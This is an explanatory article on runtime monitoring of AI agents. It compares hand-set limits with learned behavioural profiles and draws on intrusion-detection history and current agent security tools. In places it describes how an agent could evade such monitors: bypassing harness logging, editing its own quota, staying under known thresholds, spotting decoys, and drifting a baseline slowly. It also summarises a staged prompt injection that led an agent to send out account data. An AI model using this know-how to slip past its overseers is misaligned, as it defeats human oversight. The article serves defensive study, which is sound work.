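# Fixed limits and deviation detection in the runtime monitoring of AI agents

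## What is watched and how an alarm is decided

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching what an agent does while it works and raising an alarm when its behaviour looks wrong. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a database. Developers also test agents before release, but tests cover only the situations their designers thought of. A monitor watches the agent on the job, while it handles real data and holds credentials (passwords and keys) for real systems.

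Monitors differ mostly in what they treat as suspicious. Some compare the agent's activity with limits a person set in advance, such as a maximum number of processes per hour, a cap on the data sent out, or a ban on reading certain files. Others use past activity to establish what the agent normally does and raise an alarm when it does something else. A third group checks whether the content of the agent's actions makes sense for the task, often using a second language model. Security engineers developed the first two approaches in the 1980s to catch break-ins on shared computers, a field called intrusion detection, and its vocabulary is now used for agents almost unchanged. Google, for example, now has a system named Agent Anomaly Detection. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it monitors agents for suspicious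 behaviour, policy violations and tool misuse.

### What an agent leaves behind on a computer

The language model in an agent only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests that each name a tool and give its arguments, such as the command to run or the address to fetch. The harness, the software around the model, passes each call to the tool, returns the reply to the model and usually writes a log. The agent's trace is the ordered record of the calls and their results in one session.

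When a tool call runs a command, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory, and that process can start others. To open a file or reach the network, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent instructed to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. On a Linux machine, that instruction can lead to system calls that open the source files (`openat2`) and start a compiler and then the tests (`execve`). Connecting to another machine requires a separate system call (`connect`), and the data that the agent's environment sends to other machines is its outbound traffic. Credential accesses also show up in system calls and outbound traffic, because a key usually sits in a file or in a secrets service that the agent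 has to contact over the network.

*Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) repeats a figure from the security company Sysdig's product launch of about seven processes in the kernel for every action an agent writes in its log. This is an early figure from a vendor, and the true ratio must vary enormously with the work, since listing a folder takes one process and a large build can take hundreds. Still, there is little doubt that processes generally outnumber logged actions, so a limit on processes and a limit on tool calls are different rules, even if both look like measures of how busy the agent is.

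The agent also produces self-reports, which are any statements it makes about status, progress or past actions, such as "all tests pass" or "I did not touch the database". A harness log is not a self-report because ordinary software writes it, but a log file that the agent can edit deserves little more trust than a self-report.

### Where a sensor can sit

A sensor inside the harness has access to the most context. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for systems that check agents' actions, notes that code in this position can directly access the user's original request, the conversation so far and the arguments of each tool call. Such a sensor is also the easiest to bypass, because it records only the calls that pass through the code it wraps, and a single shell command can start programs that the harness never logs. Monitoring software that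 shares a process with the agent's own code is also exposed to malicious code in that process. The monitoring design in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that its sensors and monitoring code are correct, and does not isolate them from malicious Python code running alongside them.

The kernel is the opposite case. On Linux, a mechanism called eBPF lets an administrator run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, where they see every system call from the monitored processes, however the agent made it. An agent could avoid such a sensor only by compromising the kernel or moving its work to another machine. But kernel data is poor evidence of an action's purpose. It shows a connection and a write, not that the agent emailed a customer list, and encryption hides the payload of most network traffic. Errico therefore lets a kernel sensor enforce flat prohibitions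 on addresses, file paths and system calls, but holds that it cannot decide on its own whether an action fits what the user asked for. Without help, a kernel sensor can supply little more than counts and forbidden accesses, which are the data that fixed limits use.

A network gateway sits between the agent and the machines it communicates with. A basic gateway can monitor only where traffic goes and how much there is. One that can parse the agent's tool protocol, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, can monitor each tool call in full. The agent's code cannot bypass the gateway if the network allows no other route. The gateway cannot monitor what stays on the agent's machine, such as local files and shell commands. Errico adds that it also lacks the user's original request unless someone arranges to pass it along.

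The last position is the cloud account, the customer's account with the company that hosts its servers and data. Cloud providers keep audit logs that record each request to their services, the identity behind it and the time. These logs sit outside the agent's machine, so an agent that controls the machine cannot rewrite them unless its credentials also give it access to the log settings. They don't record what happens inside the machine, and they don't distinguish between agents that share an identity. Network traffic can also be hard to trace to a particular agent. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) gives a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team may have the traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it. Customers who rent a finished agent from a vendor can monitor the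 least, because the harness, kernel and network all belong to someone else. Errico sees no remedy there except for vendors to let customers attach their own checks.

Each position misses something, so some designs combine two. AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, attaches one probe to the encryption library, where it can copy the text passing between agent and model in readable form, and another to the kernel, where it records new processes, opened files and connections. It links the two streams by descent (which process started which), by time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and by matching a filename or address in the model's reply with the arguments of a later system call. On three programming tasks, each run three times, it added between 0.4% and 4.9% to the running time. Zheng and colleagues also staged an attack in which a project's README file led the agent to a web page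 with a hidden instruction to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole chain and condensed 521 raw events into 37. This single test shows that combining the streams works, but not how often such a system would catch attacks in general.

Wherever it is placed, a sensor can either observe an action or hold it until a check is complete. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* distinguishes the two as observation events and decision events, and notes that receiving a message before the action does not by itself give the monitor control, since a sensor configured to observe lets the action go ahead regardless. The same rule can be used with either kind of sensor, but a false alarm from an observing sensor wastes an analyst's time, while one from a holding sensor stops legitimate work. Errico argues, however, that an alarm raised after an action may come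 too late to help, because agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute and many of the effects are irreversible.

### Where the line comes from

When a sensor delivers a number, such as the count of processes an agent started in the past hour, the monitor has to compare it with a threshold. Approaches differ in how they set that threshold.

A fixed-threshold tripwire, or fixed limit, is a hand-set rule that fires when a count, a volume or an access crosses a stated line, regardless of what the agent usually does. A deviation detector fires when behaviour departs from what was normal in past data, and it comes in two forms. A threshold-based anomaly detector compares a count per interval with a single level derived from data and applied to all agents. A profile-based detector builds a profile, which is a statistical description of the normal behaviour of one agent or one kind of task, and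 compares the agent's behaviour with it.

The two forms of deviation detector are standard categories from the monitoring of human users. The lecture notes *Intruders part1* (2025) describe thresholds as "independent of user" and contrast them with profiles of each user's activity. A Hofstra University slide, *Statistical Anomaly Categories*, says a common threshold is likely to produce either many false alarms or many misses. If one account does ten times the work of another, for example, a threshold low enough to catch trouble in the quiet account will fire constantly on the busy one. The research institute SRI used profiles instead in its NIDES system, which learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole, and flagged significant departures.

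Dorothy Denning, then also at SRI, had laid the groundwork in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that someone who exploits a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally, so a program could find security violations by looking for abnormal patterns in the system's audit records. The program needs a measure, such as a count of events, the time between two events, or the amount of a resource that an activity consumes. It also needs a statistical model for judging whether a new measurement is abnormal, and Denning listed five.

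The first is the operational model, which compares the new measurement with fixed limits. Her example was password failures: more than ten in a short time, say, suggests an attempted break-in. The second uses the mean of past measurements and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter around the mean. With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a measurement is abnormal if it lies outside the band

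*m* ± *d* × *s*

where *d* is a number that the operator picks. An old result in probability theory, Chebyshev's inequality, guarantees that the chance of falling outside the band is at most 1/*d*², whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4 that is one measurement in 16, or as many as three alarms every two days from an hourly count. If the counts followed the familiar bell curve, the figure would be about one in 16,000. So the same band can be noisy or nearly silent depending on the shape of the data.

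The multivariate model checks combinations of measures, since two values can each be normal but unusual together. The Markov model estimates from past records how often each kind of event follows another, and treats very rare transitions as abnormal. For an agent, that might be opening an outside connection immediately after reading a credential. The time-series model uses the spacing of events as well as their order and values, so it can detect slow drifts but needs more computation. Another Hofstra slide, *Statistical Anomaly Detection*, lists the same five models and calls the mean and standard deviation "crude for intrusion detection".

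Denning treated the fixed limit as one statistical model among others, and remarked that although the operational model makes no use of earlier measurements, whoever sets the limits has presumably learned from them. NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a guide that the US standards agency published in 2001, also classes threshold detection as anomaly detection, and allows the permissible level to be either static or adjustable to the values observed over time. The guide describes a hybrid in which a "threshold-based anomaly detector" works out the normal number of files for a particular user and a hand-written rule fires at ten percent above it. (This is a looser use of the term than the one above, since the level belongs to a single user.) A fixed limit and a learned line can thus be the same code with the same number in it. In practice they differ when the agent's work changes, because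 a learned line moves once someone or something re-estimates it, while a fixed limit stays where it is until a person changes it.

Neither form has an up-to-date official standard. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) replaced the 2001 text, and NIST later retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it. Learned baselines are also less common for agents than for people. In a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, summarised by Help Net Security, 76.2% of respondents said their organisations keep baselines for user sign-ins, while roughly half said they keep them for AI agents. Nearly half rated their organisations as not at all effective at establishing what is normal for an agent.

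### Other things called tripwires

Security people have used "tripwire" for several devices besides a limit on activity. Tripwire, a program from the early 1990s, stores checksums of important files and reports when one changes. Decoys are more relevant to agents. They are false credentials, files or tools with no legitimate use, so any access to one raises an alarm. The older literature calls a decoy machine a honey pot. A rule against reading a real production key is similar, but a violation is weaker grounds for an alarm because someone may have a legitimate reason to read the key.

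In writing on AI policy, "tripwire" often refers to a level of capability. In 2024, for example, Holden Karnofsky wrote of "tripwire capabilities": if a test finds that a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer has committed to stronger safeguards before going further. The evidence for this kind of tripwire comes mainly from tests of what a model can do, whereas a fixed limit on an agent applies to what it did in the last hour. Nick Bostrom's tripwires for a superintelligent system, which shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity, are closer to fixed limits.

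### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions or intervals that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that point to real misbehaviour. The base rate is the share of sessions that contain misbehaviour. It depends on the agents and their work, so adjusting the monitor does not change it. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so the same monitor can have good precision in a test full of attacks and poor precision in an office where misbehaviour is rare.

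Recall is hard to measure outside a staged test, because nobody has a list of the misbehaviour that raised no alarm. A published false-positive rate means little without its unit, such as per hour or per session. If a monitor checks every hour and wrongly fires in 1% of harmless hours, about 8% of harmless eight-hour sessions will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the hours are independent.

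### Four hours of a coding agent

To compare the approaches, we can use an invented company whose coding agent writes and tests software and can also use a few internal tools, including one that edits customer records. In the past, the agent has started an average of 120 processes an hour (standard deviation 40) and sent out an average of 20 MB an hour (standard deviation 10). It has never read the production key, the credential that controls the live systems customers use. The company's fixed limits are 500 processes an hour, 200 MB of outbound traffic an hour, and no reads of that key.

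A kernel sensor supplies the process count and the file reads, and a gateway supplies the volume and destination of the traffic. The harness log holds the tool calls with their arguments. Four hours from the agent's record stand out:

| Hour | Processes started | Outbound traffic | Reads of the production key | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | ordinary | none | The agent ran the full test suite, which was legitimate work |
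| B | ordinary | 60 MB | none | The data went to an unfamiliar host |
| C | ordinary | ordinary | one | The agent read the key once and its counts stayed normal |
| D | ordinary | ordinary | none | The agent deleted the wrong customer records through a tool it was permitted to use |

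## The case for fixed limits

A fixed limit restricts what an agent does, regardless of the cause. A coding agent might connect to an unknown machine because a web page contained a hidden instruction, because a package it installed was malicious, because training had rewarded an odd shortcut, or because a developer mistyped an address. A rule against connections to unlisted machines covers all of these cases, even if its author thought of none of them. This is the main reason to expect a fixed limit to catch misbehaviour nobody foresaw.

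A fixed limit can catch an effect with an unforeseen cause, but only if someone has listed that effect in advance. Defenders of fixed limits can answer that the list is short, because any program has to start processes, open files or use the network to get much done, and an administrator can limit each of these. This answer is good for damage that passes through the kernel but weak for business tools, where a single permitted call may be helpful or disastrous depending on which customer's record it names.

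Fixed limits also have practical advantages. A limit works on the agent's first day because it needs no training data. An auditor can read it and compare it with company policy without knowing how the agent works. The check is a simple comparison, so software can run it before each action and block any action that fails. An attacker cannot move the limit directly by feeding the monitor odd data, which may be possible with a detector that keeps relearning what is normal. But a team tired of false alarms will raise the limit, so a long run of odd activity can still shift it, though more slowly and through a change that can be traced to a person.

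### The original Tripwire

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released the Tripwire file checker in 1992, after repeated Internet break-ins had left administrators searching for hidden back doors. Their paper *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire* describes an administrator who discovers that someone logged in at 3 am as "root", the account with full control of a Unix machine, and deleted the accounting and audit files before leaving. With those records gone, the best remaining evidence is whatever the intruder changed.

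*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) explains how the program finds such changes. The administrator lists the files to watch and which of their attributes may change. Tripwire then compares the other attributes and a checksum, a short number computed from the file's whole contents, with a stored baseline. The rules can differ by file, so Tripwire can allow a log to grow without a report but report it if it shrinks, and report any change to a system program. Tripwire somewhat resembles a deviation detector because its baseline comes from the machine itself, but it uses no statistics, and a person decides whether a changed file becomes part of the new baseline.

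Users told Kim and Spafford that Tripwire had exposed several intruders. It had also exposed a failing disk and changes that administrators had made without telling their colleagues, two uses its designers had not envisioned. This is direct but modest evidence for the argument from effects, because the rule concerned altered files and a failing disk alters files. But nobody counted the intrusions that Tripwire missed, and the incidents involving the ROME agent and OpenAI's agents are a closer test of fixed limits on AI agents. The same users also said that files changed for many unforeseen reasons, and they counted the ability to update the baseline among the program's most important features. A rule that ignores causes will fire on unforeseen harmless causes as well as harmful ones.

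Kim and Spafford also showed how much a rule depends on the measurement behind it. On a workstation of the time, an attacker could alter the login program and, in 0.42 seconds, find a version whose 16-bit checksum matched the original. Matching a 32-bit checksum took four hours. Kim and Spafford therefore used much longer checksums, and advised administrators to keep the baseline on read-only media, because an intruder who could edit it could defeat the scheme. An agent's limits need the same protection, since an agent that can write to the file holding its quota can change the quota.

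### Process caps

The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* describes a built-in cap on the number of processes. An administrator puts the agent's processes in a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together, and writes the maximum number of processes to the group's `pids.max` file. Their child processes join the same group. If a new process would take the group over the maximum, the kernel refuses to create it and returns an error, while the existing processes keep running.

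The documentation's example sets the maximum to two. A shell in the group can run one simple command, because the shell and the command make two processes, but a command that needs two helpers at once fails. Groups can contain other groups, and the strictest limit above a process always applies, so an agent can't escape a cap by creating a subgroup with no cap of its own. The kernel also counts the refusals in `pids.events`. A monitor can raise an alarm when that count increases, so the administrator gets both a block and an alert from one setting.

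The cap on processes limits how many can run at once, so that a program can't exhaust the machine's supply of process numbers. It doesn't limit how many start in an hour. If an agent starts 520 processes in an hour and each lasts 30 seconds, an average of about four are running at any moment (520 × 30 / 3,600), so a cap of 100 might never block any of them. To enforce an hourly limit, a kernel sensor has to count each start as it happens.

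### Limits on outbound traffic

To enforce a cap on outbound volume, the gateway adds the size of each outgoing packet to the agent's running total, then raises an alarm or drops further packets once the total exceeds the limit. If the total resets on the hour, an agent with an hourly limit of 200 MB can send 200 MB just before the reset and another 200 MB just after it. A rolling total over the last 60 minutes prevents this, but an agent that stays within the limit can still send 4.8 GB a day.

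A destination list restricts where the data can go. In the stricter version, the list contains the machines the agent may contact, and the gateway blocks all others. For a coding agent, the list might contain the company's code repository, a package registry and the service that runs the model. The gateway can apply the list without decrypting traffic, because the destination address of an encrypted connection is still readable. In the looser version, the gateway blocks known bad destinations and allows the rest. Most of the argument from effects doesn't apply to this version, because someone must already have identified the bad machine.

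A list of permitted destinations is better than a cap on data volume at catching small thefts, because sending even one kilobyte to an unlisted machine violates the list. Its weakness is that some permitted destinations accept uploads from anyone. For example, a public code-hosting site may be essential to the agent's work but also be an easy place to leave stolen data.

### Access alarms and decoys

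An access alarm fires when the agent opens a specified file or retrieves a specified credential. For files, a kernel sensor can compare the path in each request with a short list. If the credential is in a secrets service, the service's audit log supplies the event. The rule usually needs exceptions, because some legitimate program has to use the credential. For example, a company's automatic deployment program may read the production key several times a day, and the rule has to apply to the agent but not to that program.

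Decoys avoid this problem, since no program has a reason to touch them. Tripwire's name also came from decoys. Kim and Spafford suggested placing "trap files" on a machine as tripwires against snooping intruders. Reading a file updates its access time, so an administrator can detect snooping by monitoring the access time of a file nobody needs.

A coding agent can set off a decoy file by accident, because an agent that searches a whole project for a function name will open every file in it. Putting the decoy outside the project directory helps. The company can also plant a false credential that raises an alarm when it is used, not when it is read. The key opens nothing, and the service that receives it reports any attempt to log in with it, so an innocent text search does not trigger the alarm.

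### Counts and never-events

These rules either limit a count or forbid an event entirely. A count limit applies to activity, such as starting processes, that can be legitimate both below and above the limit. Someone has to choose the number, and every choice trades false alarms against misses. For a never-event, such as reading the production key or touching a decoy, the right limit is zero, so there is no threshold to tune. An alarm means either that the agent did something it should not have or that whoever wrote the rule forgot an exception.

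Never-events also stay valid longer than limits on counts. If the company gives its agent ten times as much work, the process limit will be wrong within a day, but the agent should still never read the production key. This makes never-events the strongest part of the case for fixed limits. But a never-event works only while the agent's job doesn't require the forbidden action. Once someone asks the agent to help with deployments, reading the key may become part of the job, and the limit would then have to be a number above zero.

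### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it knows only what a program has done so far. His monitors observe a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the rule. They have no information about the future, or about other runs the program might have made. Let *p*(σ) mean that the run σ is acceptable. A rule that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

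1. Each run is judged alone: a program obeys the rule exactly when *p*(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
2. Nothing redeems a bad beginning: if *p*(τ) fails for a finite run τ, then it fails for every run that begins with τ.
3. Every violation appears in finite time: if *p*(σ) fails, it already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property, meaning that a particular bad thing never happens. A maximum of 500 process starts an hour qualifies, because nothing the agent does after the 501st start can undo the violation. A ban on reading a key also qualifies, as do rules that depend on earlier actions, which Basin and his co-authors (2012) note in summarising the result. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read"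 and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. Sending is not permitted in the second state, so the monitor stops the program the first time it tries to send a message.

A monitor that watches a single run cannot determine whether an email leaks a customer list, because that depends on whether the email would have been different if the list had been different. Schneider shows that such a monitor cannot enforce exactly the rule "no leaks". It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, which prevents the leak but also blocks a good deal of legitimate work. A cap on outbound volume is useful for limiting the size of a leak, but it doesn't prevent leaks, since a cap of 200 MB permits a leak of 60 MB.

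Some safety properties can't be enforced either. Suppose a company requires its agent to report in every 60 seconds. A monitor can detect a missed deadline, but it can't prevent one by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. Schneider made this point about a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource.

None of this favours hand-set limits over learned profiles, because a profile that has stopped learning is also a test applied to one run at a time, and the same boundary applies. Schneider's finding that rules can be combined does help the case for limits. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so a company can write and review each rule separately. A new rule never weakens an old one, but it may well stop more legitimate work. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything is perfectly secure but stops all legitimate work.

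Schneider attached two warnings that are important for agents. The monitor must be isolated from the program it watches, and the rule must cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. For an agent with a shell, a ban on sending data must cover email, web requests, code uploads and even lookups of machine names, because each lookup can carry a few bytes of data out.

### Refusing an action or stopping the agent

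A monitor that detects a violation can alert someone, block the action or stop the agent. The Linux process cap blocks the action, and the agent gets an error message, which the model reads like any other output. The agent may then try to reach the same goal another way. Schneider's monitors stop the agent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks from machines far more capable than people, Nick Bostrom described tripwires as mechanisms that automatically detect and react to containment failures or attempted transgressions. They are a form of what he called capability control, which limits what an AI can do without changing its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the proposal as testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. The test could concern the system's behaviour, abilities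 or content, and the developers might add honey pots to tempt a badly motivated system into revealing itself.

The guide also cautions that tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without providing a way to use it safely, while someone less careful may build another with no controls. It concedes that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system could still be useful or help bring about a more stable situation. Stalling is usually enough for a company that only wants to keep its coding agent away from the production key. A more pressing objection is that a system with full control of its own hardware could remove its tripwires, so they depend on the isolation that Schneider requires.

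One practical advantage of fixed limits is that an auditor can read them, but this conflicts with Bostrom's wish for secrecy. The agent may also be able to read the rules, or work them out by trial and error. This matters more for some rules than for others. A blocked destination stays blocked even if the agent knows about it, but a volume alarm loses much of its value because the agent can stay just below the threshold. A decoy is worthless if the agent recognises it.

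Kim and Spafford were wary of automatic reactions of any kind, and designed Tripwire only to report. They feared that rules would trigger by accident, that the reaction itself might be faulty, and that an attacker might set it off deliberately to deny people the use of the machine. These worries apply most to stopping an agent because of a count, since legitimate work can push a count over the limit. They apply much less to refusing a connection to an unlisted machine, which only makes one connection fail and perhaps annoys a developer.

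### A current system for hosted agents

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes two groups of detectors, all still in preview, for agents that customers run on Google's hosting service. These detectors are separate from Google's anomaly detector. One group monitors the processes, scripts and software libraries in the agent's environment, and the other reads cloud audit logs and the agent's own output logs. The service reports findings to the customer in near real time.

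Most of the detectors look for never-events. Some fire when a command searches for private keys or passwords, when a program tries to break out of its container (its isolated environment), or when a process gives a remote machine control of a command shell. Others fire when an agent copies data from the customer's databases to storage outside the organisation, or tries to reach data behind a protective perimeter. A few look for repetition or volume, such as port scanning (trying many network entry points in turn), bulk deletion and repeated "permission denied" errors.

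Google Cloud also grades some of the findings by severity. Copying a database table out of the organisation is high by default, and repeated permission errors are medium. Fetching an access token from the metadata server, a local service that hands out credentials, is low. The last detector has "anomalous" in its name, but its description mentions only that an agent fetched a token. Ordinary client software does this too, which probably explains the low grade.

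Two of the service's detectors use machine learning rather than fixed rules to judge whether the text of a Bash or Python script is malicious, and Google Cloud says they can identify new malicious code. Several others depend on lists of known bad programs and web addresses, so they lack the main advantage claimed for limits on effects. The process that collects events can also take up to a minute to start, and a short session might be over by then.

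One of the detectors fires when a process launches a compiler inside the container, because attackers sometimes build their tools on the machine they have entered. This limit makes sense for an agent that answers questions about invoices, which should never launch a compiler, but it would fire constantly for an agent that writes software in a compiled language.

### The limits applied to the four hours

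The invented company's three limits give these results:

| Hour | Measurement and limit | Alarm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 process starts, limit 500 | Yes | False alarm on a legitimate test run |
| B | 60 MB sent, limit 200 MB | No | Missed transfer to an unfamiliar host |
| C | One read of the key, limit zero | Yes | Forbidden access caught |
| D | All three measures within limits | No | Missed deletion of the wrong records |

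The alarm in hour C is the clearest success. The agent's counts were normal, but a single event triggered the rule, and nobody had to know why the agent sought the key.

Hour A shows the difficulty with counts. An ordinary run of the tests crossed the limit, even though the limit was more than four times the agent's hourly average. If the monitor only sends alerts, somebody loses a few minutes checking this one. If it refuses new processes after the 500th, the tests fail, and the agent may spend the next hour looking for a nonexistent bug in the code.

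Hour B passes because the company limited the volume of uploads but not their destinations. A list of permitted hosts would have caught the transfer at the first connection, so a defender of fixed limits could fairly say the company chose the wrong rule. Lowering the cap to 50 MB would also have caught it, but would have triggered an alarm on any legitimate upload of that size.

Hour D is harder to address with fixed limits. The company could cap deletions per hour, which would limit the damage from a mass deletion, or remove the deletion tool. But if the agent deletes the wrong three records, the count is correct and the tool is permitted. A rule could catch this only if someone had specified in advance which records were off limits.

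### Which agents suit limits

Fixed limits suit agents with narrow, repetitive work. An agent that reads incoming invoices, looks up each supplier in one database and drafts a reply needs perhaps two network destinations and no shell or compiler. Its administrator can forbid nearly everything else, and can set the few remaining numeric limits close to normal use because the work varies little from day to day. Most of the useful rules will forbid an action outright rather than limit how often it happens.

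A coding agent is close to the opposite. It may start hundreds of processes, download third-party packages and run code it has just written, then do none of this in the following hour. A process limit low enough to catch modest misuse will also be triggered by the test suite, and raising it enough to permit the test suite allows a lot of misuse. Its destination list will also be longer and more likely to include sites that accept uploads.

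Defenders of limits reply that it is better to set a limit for each kind of task than one limit per agent. The company could allow 200 process starts an hour for editing and 2,000 for a full test run. Linux control groups suit this because the administrator can give each task its own group and cap inside a larger group that sets the overall maximum. Hour A would then raise no alarm, and the agent would still be limited to 200 process starts an hour while it edited documentation.

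The reply is a good one, but someone has to write and maintain a limit for each kind of task, and real requests often mix several. The monitor also has to know which task is under way. If the agent gets a higher limit by announcing that it is about to run the tests, the limit depends on the agent's own word. The person or scheduling system that assigns the work can more safely set the limit when the task begins, but only if somebody can say in advance what the task will involve. A coding agent is often just asked to fix a bug, when neither the developer nor the agent knows yet whether that means changing one line or rebuilding the whole project.

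## The case for learned profiles

People who favour learned profiles doubt that anyone can list every harmful act in advance. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue that writing comprehensive rules for an agent takes a lot of manual work, and that the rules still miss some attacks. A learned profile needs only a record of the agent's ordinary behaviour. If a hijacked or confused agent acts differently from one that is doing its job, the monitor can raise an alarm even if nobody foresaw that attack or error.

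Many harmful acts are ordinary ones done in the wrong place or in the wrong amount, so even a complete list of acts that are always wrong would miss them. A single rule covering both an invoice agent and a coding agent has to allow compilers, but a profile of the invoice agent would show that it has never used one.

Fixed limits are also a problem in quiet hours. Suppose the invented company's coding agent starts only 10 processes an hour at night, with a standard deviation of 5. The limit of 500 has to leave room for the busiest afternoon, so activity at 3 am could rise fiftyfold without an alarm. A profile with its own average for the night could trigger an alarm at 26.

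Profiles also differ from one site to the next. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, saw this as a strength because an attack that goes unnoticed at one site may still stand out at another. An attacker can read a vendor's standard rules and rehearse against them, which is harder to do with a profile built from a site's private logs.

### Distance from the mean

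The simplest profile consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each measure. The monitor expresses a new measurement *x* as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

The rule fires when *z* is above 3 or below −3, which is Denning's band with *d* = 3. Because *z* has no units, the same rule works for processes, megabytes and database queries. Someone still has to choose the threshold of 3, but nobody has to pick a separate number for each agent.

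If the hourly counts followed a bell curve, this would mean roughly one false alarm every 15 days for each measure. For other distributions, Chebyshev's inequality allows up to nearly three a day. An agent's activity probably doesn't follow a bell curve closely, since a few builds and test runs can produce many times the activity of an ordinary hour.

The rule can also miss deviations in one direction. The coding agent's process count has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40, so the band runs from 0 to 240. An hour with no processes therefore raises no alarm, even if the agent has crashed or moved its work elsewhere.

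### An average that follows the work

A mean from last month's data becomes wrong when the agent gets more work. A moving average corrects it after each measurement:

*m*_new = (1 − *a*) *m*_old + *a* *x*

The operator chooses *a*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average follows new data. With *a* = 0.1, an hour with 520 processes moves the average from 120 to 160. Each measurement's weight halves after about seven further updates. If the agent's normal load doubled to 240 processes an hour, the average would rise halfway to the new level in about seven hours and nine-tenths of the way in about 22.

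The monitor needs to store only the current average, not the past counts. SRI likewise wanted the profiles in NIDES to need as little historical data as possible.

The monitor must also update the spread, which it can do by applying the same formula to the squared distance from the old mean. After the hour with 520 processes, the standard deviation would jump from 40 to about 132 and the upper edge of the band from 240 to about 556. A second test run of the same size in the next hour would pass. This is convenient if the first alarm was false, but a real attack would widen the band just as much. The operator can keep hours that raised an alarm out of the average until someone has reviewed them, but alarms will then continue after a legitimate change until that review. This precaution doesn't help against an attacker who raises activity slowly enough to avoid an alarm.

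### Sequences of system calls

A count does not record the order of events. Forrest and colleagues profiled Unix programs by the order of their system calls, ignoring the calls' timing and arguments. They took the idea from the immune system, which can attack a germ it has never encountered because it distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Their main test case was `sendmail`, a mail-delivery program that ran with full control of the machine and had several well-documented weaknesses.

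They built the profile by sliding a short window along a record of normal system calls and noting which calls followed which, and at what distance. In their example, the normal sequence is:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

With a lookahead of three calls, the database records that `open` can be followed by `read` or `getrlimit` one place later, by `mmap` two places later, and by `mmap` or `close` three places later. It has similar entries for the other calls. Suppose a new sequence is identical except that its fourth call is `open` instead of `mmap`. Four of its 18 pairs of calls are then missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

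For `sendmail`, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of, including long, encrypted, forwarded and bounced mail. Handling them took more than 1.5 million system calls, but these were much more repetitive than the program's many features would suggest. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost all of these appeared within the first 3,000 calls of a run.

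Other programs looked clearly different. When Forrest and colleagues compared normal runs of ten other commands with the `sendmail` database, the mismatch rates ranged from about 5% to 32%. They then recorded three attacks on `sendmail`, one on the printing program `lpr` (with a database of its own), two failed break-ins and one harmless fault:

| Event | Mismatches, window of six |
|---|---|
| Attack that appends a message to a protected file | 4.1% |
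| Attack that overflows a buffer through the system log, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias that unpacks files | 0.3% |
| Attack on `lpr` that overwrites a file | 1.4% |
| Two failed break-ins | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Forwarding loop between two mailboxes, no attacker | 1.8% |

Every attack left a trace, although the database had no information about any of them. This is the best early evidence that profiles can catch what nobody foresaw. But the forwarding loop, a simple configuration mistake, scored higher than two of the four successful attacks, because the score measures how unusual a run is, not whether it is malicious.

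The experiment also did not establish a false-positive rate. Forrest and colleagues reported mismatches without choosing a threshold, and their normal data came from artificial messages rather than a busy mail server. They expected their method to miss two kinds of attack entirely. In a race-condition attack, the intruder gains access to a file before a program restricts access to it, so the program makes only normal calls. The monitored programs also behave normally when someone logs in with a stolen password.

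### From programs to agents

Forrest and colleagues argued that the profiles were stable because a program's code is mostly fixed, so its system calls occur at fixed places. They preferred to profile programs rather than users because a privileged program does a limited range of things and its behavior changes little. Some AI agents, such as an invoice agent with a fixed routine, resemble `sendmail` in this respect, but others, such as coding agents, do not.

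Much research has built on Forrest's method, but it doesn't settle whether the method works for AI agents. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) traces decades of work on system-call anomalies to the method and notes that none of the standard datasets includes agents based on language models.

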